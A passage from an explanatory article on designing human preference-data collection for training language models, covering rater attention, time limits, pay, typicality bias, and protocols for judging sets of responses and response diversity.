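The researchers predicted that distraction would strengthen the effect of repetition. They found no difference in their first experiment, with 132 people, and in the next two they found that distraction weakened the effect. People who counted vowels more accurately also showed a larger repetition effect. Inattention could explain both results, since someone who barely reads a claim gains little familiarity with it and may answer at random.

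There is even less evidence on fatigue. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* suggests that boredom during sessions longer than an hour may have increased the effect of repetition, but does not test this.

Extra time does not help everyone equally. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. The extra time helped people who began without a chatbot write better essays and remember more of the documents, but it did little for people who had one from the start. The participants did not compare AI responses, so the evidence is only indirect for preference collection, but it gives a reason to doubt that a longer deadline will help raters who let a chatbot do their reading.

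These experiments support giving raters enough time, because hurried people judge less accurately. However, the experiments don't show that more time will lower α.

### Labels that record no preference

More time also can't reveal a preference that a rater doesn't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that collectors should check whether a label records a preference at all before deciding how to combine labels. The paper borrows two concepts from behavioural science. A non-attitude, from research on public opinion, is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because the form requires it. A constructed preference, from research on decision-making, is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out.

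The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, where people scored responses out of 100. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person scored near-identical items more than once, 19.9% of pairs differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the prompt and response were identical but the scores differed by that much. They called 25 of these non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences, and attributed most of the rest to problems such as careless reading.

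All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the figure of 25 in 44 doesn't mean that over half of all preference labels reflect no real opinion. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content. They treated unstable scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, so their finding that generic content produced only non-attitudes is close to circular.

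Wording also affected scores in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. People gave scores more than 30 points apart to 16.7% of prompt pairs that meant the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain these inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the paper leaves open whether removing them produces a better reward model.

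They propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and asking several questions about the same underlying value. For typicality bias, rewording is the most useful. A rater who always picks the familiar joke will probably pick it again next week or when the jokes swap places, and so will look consistent. But if the collector rewrites the unusual response in more familiar words, keeping its idea, and the rater's choice changes, the wording probably decided the original choice. The new version may also be clearer, so someone should check that rewording has not improved the response in other ways.

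Dropping inconsistent raters can raise the typicality rate, because their random choices pull it towards 50%. The remaining raters may also include those who most consistently prefer familiar text.

### Why response times can mislead

Most annotation software records how long each judgment takes, but comparing typicality rates for fast and slow answers can mislead because difficult pairs can take longer. Suppose that time has no effect on bias. Raters settle clear pairs in 40 seconds and choose the more typical response half the time. They take 80 seconds on close pairs and choose the more typical response 60% of the time. The higher typicality rate among slow answers could then be mistaken for an effect of careful thought. The slower reading that de Langis and colleagues found among annotators who disagreed may likewise reflect difficult pairs.

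Comparing raters who spent different amounts of time on the same pair controls for differences between pairs, but faster raters may be more skilled, more careless or more used to the task. Only randomly assigning time limits can separate the effect of time from the effects of these differences among raters.

A collector could first let a small group work without a time limit and record their median time per word. In the main test, the collector would give each pair to some raters with a deadline slightly shorter than that pace would require, and to others with ample time. Sultan and colleagues chose their limit this way, setting it at six seconds after a pilot with a median time of 6.9 seconds. Results from two-second deadlines, like the one for the line drawings, would have little bearing on ordinary annotation. The collector should also count missed deadlines, because the missing answers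 will come disproportionately from hard pairs.

As in the pilot described earlier, the analysis should compare α with the weight on a known quality difference. If the deadline reduces the weight on quality but leaves α unchanged, typicality has gained relative influence.

### Pay, pace and session length

De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. Ignoring the tutorial, that is 30 cents a pair, so a rater earns $12 an hour by spending 90 seconds on each pair and $24 by spending 45. Hourly pay removes this reward for skimming, but also the reward for working steadily. A reasonable compromise is hourly pay with a small bonus for catching planted errors. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would be a mistake, because it rewards raters for guessing the usual verdict and discourages votes for unusual responses. None of the studies above compared payment schemes.

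**Minimum reading time.** The two responses in that study together had about 272 words. At roughly 325 milliseconds per word, reading both takes nearly a minute and a half. Some participants complained that the mouse method slowed them down, so a minimum of about 45 seconds for a pair of that length seems a cautious starting point. The minimum should vary with word count. Locking the button until then doesn't ensure that people read, so de Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later part of each response. Asking one on a random tenth of pairs would limit the added work. Where the task allows, shorter responses would also leave raters less to skip.

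No experiment here identifies a safe maximum session length. A collector can start with sessions of 30 to 40 minutes and put the pairs in random order, so that late pairs are no harder than early ones. If α rises during a session, the cause may be fatigue or repeated exposure to stock phrases, which could make those phrases more appealing or more tiresome. Giving a random half of the raters a break midway helps distinguish the two, because rest should reduce fatigue without undoing the exposure.

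Repeating about 5% of pairs several days later checks raters' consistency with little extra work. Half the repeats should keep the original order and half should reverse it, to separate changes of mind from a preference for one side of the screen. Some inconsistency is normal, as the earlier retest with ten people found, and a rater who changes a few slight preferences has done nothing wrong. Someone who reverses strong preferences as often as slight ones probably needs a shorter session or clearer instructions.

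## Collecting preferences over sets and distributions of responses

Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke every morning probably wants a different one each day. Even careful raters cannot record that preference if they can only pick the better of two jokes. To capture it, data collectors have to ask about several responses together or keep the full distribution of many people's answers.

### Why single scores cannot express a wish for variety

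Suppose a user would rather hear jokes A and B than hear A twice or B twice. A reward model scores each joke separately, so the natural value for two jokes is the sum of their scores. Hearing A twice is then worth 2r(A), hearing B twice 2r(B), and hearing one of each r(A) + r(B). The last sum is exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't exceed both. No scores can therefore represent this preference, however many comparisons the reward model learns from.

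Training also fails to reward variety across responses. A model's average reward is the sum of each response's score times its probability. Moving probability to the highest-scoring response never lowers that sum, so only the KL penalty keeps the model from giving the same answer every time.

Even with the penalty, the trained model may favor a response more strongly than raters do. Suppose raters prefer joke A to joke B by 60 to 40, and the base model writes each joke half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The training formula then gives odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β for A over B in the trained model. With β = 1, the model tells joke A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.5, it tells A 69% of the time, and with β = 0.1, about 98%.

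Typicality bias doesn't affect the ratings in this example, because both jokes are equally likely under the base model. Even a protocol that reduced α to zero would produce a model that nearly always tells the same joke.

How much this harms users depends on how many responses they see. Suppose 60% of users like only joke A and 40% like only joke B. If each user hears one joke, a model that always tells A pleases 60% of them, while a model that tells A 60% of the time pleases only 52%. If each user hears two jokes, drawn independently, the model that tells A 98% of the time gives 62% of users at least one joke they like. The figure is 76% for the 60–40 model and 100% for a set containing both jokes. Comparisons of single responses are therefore a reasonable guide when a user sees one answer and never returns, but many people use a chatbot repeatedly.

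### Four questions about sets

The table lists four questions a collector could ask. The reading times assume 136-word responses, about the average in the study by de Langis and colleagues, read at 325 milliseconds per word.

| Question | What the rater reads | What the answer records | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is better? | Two sets of four responses | A choice that can reflect both quality and variety | 5.9 minutes |
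| How varied is this set? | One set of four | A score for variety alone | 2.9 minutes |
| Which responses are acceptable? | One set of four | A yes or no for each response | 2.9 minutes |
| Which of two responses is more like a third? | Three responses | A judgment of similarity, without quality | 2.2 minutes |

Researchers often avoid these questions by computing variety from shared words or embeddings. But they need human judgments to check such measures, and the studies that collected those judgments show how well people can assess variety.

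### Rating and comparing sets

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether crowdworkers can recognise variety of content. One group of workers wrote five responses to a prompt that were as different as possible, then chose one response and rephrased it five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in ideas. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while another set contained five versions of "Not much".

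Other workers rated each set's variety from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. The table shows how accurately the best cutoff on each measure separated the two kinds of set.

| Writing task | Human ratings | Best neural measure | Share of distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a short story | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replying to a comment | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Completing a three-word prompt | 89% | 82% | 68% |

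People did best on all three tasks, though they only narrowly beat the best neural measure on replies. Asking about variety of content gave about the same results as asking about variety in general, so the general question seems to be enough.

Rating the whole set was also cheaper than rating the similarity of every pair in it. At $0.18 per rating, ten ratings for each of 200 sets cost $360. Judging all ten pairs in a set of five cost $1,120 for the same number of sets, even at $0.056 per judgment. In a separate test on replies, where sets differed in sampling temperature, pairwise judgments correlated less strongly with temperature (0.74) than whole-set ratings did (0.81).

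In a pilot, graduate students gave low variety ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, and they found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once. In the main study, Tevet and Berant therefore asked workers to write a response of their own, rate the quality of one response in the set, and then ignore quality when rating variety. A collector concerned about typicality bias should copy these steps, because a rater who thinks less of unfamiliar responses and lets quality affect the variety rating may score an unusual set as less varied than it is.

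Asking annotators to compare two sets avoids differences in how they use a rating scale, but trained annotators still disagree. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, showed five linguistically trained people 70 pairs of sets and asked which set was more diverse. Each set had four sentences built from the same everyday words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.45. If both answers were equally common, two annotators would agree on about 72% of pairs.

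GPT-4o scored each set five times, and its choices matched an individual annotator's 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators apparently matched one another less often, which can happen when people share a standard but make separate mistakes. If so, pooling several raters per pair would help. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse set directly, it chose the second one 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. Human raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also leaned slightly towards the second response, although Zhang, Peng and Bollegala assume that order does not affect people. A collector should therefore randomise the order for people too.

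Scores can also work if only each set's score relative to the others counts. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) had crowdworkers score several groups of responses to the same prompts, and treated scores of 1, 2 and 2 as equivalent to 2, 5 and 5. Collectors who do this should put each worker's scores on a common scale before averaging them, or the workers who use the widest range will influence the average most.

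#### Whether people prefer the more varied set

People can recognise that a set is varied without preferring it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, asked people which of two sets of images they preferred, without telling them how either set was made. One set contained the images from the generator Stable Diffusion that best matched the prompt according to an automatic score. The other came from a search for images that were both good and different from one another. The table gives the results from Amazon Mechanical Turk (n = 50) for prompts about one subject, such as a bear in a national park.

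| Answer | Preferred set | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Set from the search for variety | 58.4% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary set | 31.9% | 24.8% |
| Cannot determine | 9.7% | 8.6% |

Most people saw more variety in the first set, and most preferred it. This is some evidence that people will choose variety when the question allows it, but variety may not be the only reason for their choice. The varied images also matched their prompts slightly better on the automatic score (68.47 against 67.64). In the published example, the varied images form an orderly grid, with large bears on one side and small ones on the other, and people may have liked the arrangement. Text is a harder test because people can't take in eight paragraphs of advice at a glance, as they can a grid of images.

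### Judging which responses are alike

Similarity judgments let a collector learn what counts as a different response without asking which response is better. In the method that Ding and colleagues propose, a rater sees a reference item x₁ and says whether x₂ or x₃ is more like it. The system then places every item at a point z in a space with only a few dimensions. If the rater says that x₂ is closer, training reduces the loss

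max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the similar item is closer than the other by at least m.

The system next divides this space into cells and searches for the best image in each, maximising the sum of the best scores. An image in an empty cell usually raises this total, but a second image in an occupied cell raises it only if it scores higher than the first.

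This design would limit the effect of typicality bias. If one cell held coffee jokes about muggings and another held jokes about espresso, a biased quality score might favor the most hackneyed espresso joke. But it could not cause a mugging joke to replace an espresso joke, because the score would only rank jokes within the same cell.

The experiments don't show how well this works with live raters. For robot and maze tasks, the researchers calculated the similarity answers from known positions. For images, they used a model trained on earlier human judgments. The method worked better when the learned space predicted held-out similarity judgments more accurately. A collector can measure this accuracy to decide when to stop paying for more judgments.

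Similarity judgments can be cheap when the texts are short. *GENIE* (2026), which measures novelty in stories feature by feature, paid each of four experienced annotators $150 for 1,500 judgments of features such as setting and narrative perspective. The work took about five hours, or about 12 seconds per judgment, and each judgment cost 10 cents. Agreement was moderately high, and highest for narrative perspective, which has few possible answers. The researchers hired only people whose pilot answers fitted the guidelines, which probably raised agreement. Comparing whole stories would take much longer.

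Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two responses as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names therefore does not count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs themselves and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier matched their labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

They combine this definition with quality to give a value for a sequence of k responses:

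U = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

uᵢ is the quality of response i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the response differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The patience p, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another response after seeing one. Telling the same joke of quality 8 four times is worth 2.7, while telling four different jokes of quality 6 is worth 6.0. Scoring each response separately would rank the repeated joke higher.

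People judged only whether responses differed. The researchers assumed the value of p, and a Skywork reward model supplied the quality scores. Preferences in Skywork's data tend to favour typical responses, so this measure may reward varied ideas but still favour familiar wording.

### Marking every acceptable response

A rater who likes both A and B still has to pick one in a forced choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the rater as first deciding which options are reasonable, then selecting one. They prove that even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices do not determine which options they found reasonable unless the form has an option for every possible combination.

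The 60–40 example shows what gets lost. Two very different groups of users could produce the same forced choices:

| Group | Choose A | Accept A | Accept B | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: each person likes one joke | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Easily pleased: everyone likes both | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the trained model almost always tells joke A, it serves 40% of the first group poorly and bores the second. Collectors can find out which group is answering by having annotators mark every joke they find acceptable.

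Marking acceptable responses could also reduce typicality bias, because raters no longer have to break ties. The bias can still affect which responses they accept. Suppose 80% of raters would accept a familiar joke, and an equally good joke is less predictable by 1 nat per token. If α is also 0.57 for the log-odds of acceptance, 69% would accept the unusual joke, so the collector would see that most raters find each joke acceptable. In a forced choice between the two, the unusual joke would win only 36% of the time.

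The evidence for this format is still mainly mathematical. Guerdan and colleagues studied labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", using simulated ratings and existing data with assumed response sets. When they used simulated ratings to choose a model judge, one rating per item on a form with every combination worked as well as three on an incomplete form. No study seems to have asked people to mark every acceptable AI response.

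For two responses, four buttons cover every possible choice: A, B, both and neither. Four responses have 16 possible combinations, so a tick box beside each response is easier. Some people will tick almost every response, just as some give a thumbs-up to anything passable. A more demanding question, such as "Which of these would you be glad to receive?", may make them more selective.

The collector should store each person's marks, not just the totals. If 60% of raters accept A and 40% accept B, showing both could satisfy anywhere from 60% to 100% of them, depending on how many of the people who accept B also accept A. With the individual marks, an analyst can calculate how many people any combination of responses would satisfy, including combinations that nobody saw as a set.

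### Keeping the full distribution of answers

A collector can ask many people a simple question and keep the distribution of their labels, rather than ask each rater a more complicated question. The largest example for open-ended requests is Infinity-Chat, the dataset from *Artificial Hivemind*. It has 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons on 50 prompts, with 25 people labeling each item.

To avoid near-copies, the researchers sorted many models' responses to each prompt into 15 clusters and took one from each. They recruited 2,296 English speakers through Prolific and paid an average of $15 an hour. In each session, raters either gave 15 ratings from 1 to 5 or made 20 comparisons on a five-point scale with a middle option for similar quality. The researchers instructed unsure raters to follow their intuition, which may have encouraged typicality bias when two responses were close in quality.

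People often disagreed about which response was better. The researchers then compared each response's average human rating with reward model scores, scores from language models acting as judges, and the likelihood of the text under other language models. They reported that all three matched human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality and when raters disagreed. The table gives correlations with the average human rating for some of the subsets.

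| Responses | Text likelihood | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Most similar 40%, selected across all prompts | 0.149 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Most similar 40%, selected within each prompt | 0.341 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| 60 most disputed, by the chance that two raters differ | 0.029 | 0.129 | 0.216 |
| 60 most disputed, by the share outside the most common answer | 0.179 | 0.322 | 0.281 |

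The match gets worse on average, but for reward models the size of the drop depends heavily on the selection method. Selecting similar responses across all prompts lowered the reward models' correlation to 0.096, while selecting them within each prompt lowered it only to 0.300. Part of the first drop probably comes from the narrower range of human ratings. Selecting within prompts preserves the differences between prompts, which may keep the correlation artificially high.

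These figures also weaken the earlier suggestion that quality explains part of the link between likelihood and preference. That suggestion relied on the correlation falling among responses of similar quality, but the correlation hardly falls when those responses are selected within each prompt.

The results for disputed responses depend just as much on how disagreement is defined. Reward models matched people's ratings much less well under one measure of disagreement, but almost as well as usual under the other. With only 60 responses, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25. Responses that divide raters also tend to have middling average ratings, which again narrows the range. It is reasonable to suspect that reward models handle divided opinion badly, but these data don't establish how badly.

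Even 25 raters give only a rough estimate of preferences for one item. If 60% of them prefer A, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so the true share could easily be 50%. With ten raters, the minimum for 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, the margin is about 30 points. Distinguishing a 60–40 split from an even one takes almost 200 people. Dense labels are therefore better for finding patterns across many items than for determining what people think of a particular joke.

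A five-point comparison records how strongly raters prefer one response over another, which a simple choice does not. If 15 raters find A much better and 10 find B much better, people are divided, and a model should probably offer both. If 15 find A slightly better and 10 find B slightly better, most people might be content with either. But a bias that all raters share still shifts the whole distribution of ratings.

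### Asking raters to predict other people's votes

Raters can also predict what other people will prefer. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 answers from 1,152 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings, or paintings by auction price. In most formats, they also predicted the other participants' most common answer.

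Some of the nine formats asked for a full ranking and others for only the top one, two or three items, and the predictions they asked for varied similarly. Participants saw four or five items at a time and answered ten or twelve questions. They earned up to $1, including 50 cents for correctly recalling one of their earlier answers, so a question cost at most about 10 cents.

Predictions help when a knowledgeable minority knows that most people will get the answer wrong. For a choice between two options, the method scores A as

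f(A) · [1 + g(B|A) / g(A|B)]

where f(A) is the share of people who vote for A, g(B|A) is the share of A's voters who predict that B will be the most common answer, and g(A|B) is the share of B's voters who predict A. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes. Only 10% of A's voters expect B to win, but 70% of B's voters expect A to win. A scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.1/0.7), or 0.69, while B scores 0.4 × (1 + 0.7/0.1), or 3.2. The method chooses B because its supporters foresaw the disagreement and A's supporters did not.

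In *SP-Rank*, this brought the combined answers much closer to the true rankings. When people ranked four items and predicted a full ranking, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.13 to 0.54 under a rule that counts head-to-head wins, and from 0.40 to 0.62 under a rule based on each item's worst head-to-head result. The largest gain, from 0.08 to 0.85, came when people picked three of five items without ordering them but predicted a full ranking. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the predictions contained an ordering that the votes lacked.

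Every question in the dataset has a factual answer, but the question of which joke is better does not. People with unusual tastes often know that their tastes are unusual, while fans of mainstream jokes may give little thought to other tastes. The formula would then choose the niche joke because its fans know they are in the minority, regardless of the joke's quality. Using the formula to correct typicality bias could easily replace that bias with one toward obscure responses.

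The predictions may still be useful as data. If raters expect a joke to be popular, they presumably see it as a conventional choice. An analyst could compare these predictions with the base model's log-probabilities to check whether the model assigns higher probability to text that people consider typical. Asking for a prediction might also help raters separate what they like from what they think people usually like. Nobody appears to have tested either idea on AI responses.

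### Problems that remain

**Reading load.** If raters earn $15 an hour, having them read two 136-word responses costs about 37 cents. Having them read two sets of four such responses costs almost $1.50 and still yields one choice. Raters may well neglect the last responses in a long set, since people skim the end of even a single response. Set-level questions therefore work best for short texts, such as 20-word jokes, where two sets of four take less than a minute to read. For longer texts, raters could judge summaries of the ideas, though a summary removes the wording through which typicality bias may act.

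Raters comparing sets of responses may judge each set by its best member, for example by choosing the set with the funniest joke and ignoring the rest. This can favour variety. If each of four different jokes independently has a 40% chance of pleasing a rater, the set has an 87% chance of containing a joke the rater likes, compared with 60% for four copies of a joke that pleases 60% of people. But raters may also choose a set with one excellent joke and three bad ones, and a model trained on that choice may learn to write all four. Asking raters to mark the acceptable responses as well as choose a set would identify the bad ones.

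**Typicality bias within sets.** Raters can still favor familiar text when they compare sets of responses. Suppose they compare a varied set with a less varied one and judge each by the average appeal of its responses. The varied set is less predictable by an average of 0.5 nats per token. With α at 0.57, the bias lowers the log-odds of choosing the varied set by 0.29. If its variety raises the log-odds by the same amount, raters will split evenly between the sets, and the collector may wrongly conclude that they don't value variety.

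To separate the two effects, the collector needs some pairs of sets that differ in variety but have similar average log-probabilities, and others that differ in log-probability but are equally varied. The log-odds of choosing one set over the other can then follow

Δquality + δ · Δvariety + α · Δℓ

where each Δ is the difference between the sets, ℓ is the average log-probability per token, and δ is the value that raters place on variety. A collector can measure variety with ratings from people who do not choose between the sets, so that their liking for one set does not affect its variety score.

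Training can discard the extra information these protocols collect. An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot represent a preference between sets. Many datasets also reduce several votes to a majority verdict. If raters prefer one kind of joke by 60 to 40, and 25 people judge each pair, the majority will choose that kind about 85% of the time. Training on these verdicts raises the fitted reward gap from 0.41 to 1.7, so even with β = 1, the model would produce the favoured kind 85% of the time instead of 60%. Training on the share of votes avoids this exaggeration, but a low β still turns a modest preference into output that is almost all one kind.

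Training would use more of the information if it rewarded the whole set and divided the credit among its responses. Each response could receive credit equal to how much the set's value would fall without it. In the divided group, a set with two copies of A and one of B satisfies everyone. Removing one copy of A changes nothing, but removing B leaves 40% of people without a joke they like, so only B receives credit. None of the studies above trained a language model on people's judgments of sets, so whether this works in practice is unknown.

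Until someone tests such methods, an easy compromise is to show raters four short responses, ask them to tick every one they would be glad to receive, and then ask for their favourite. The favourite supplies ordinary comparisons for a standard reward model, while the ticks record which responses satisfy different people. Ticking adds a few clicks but no extra reading.
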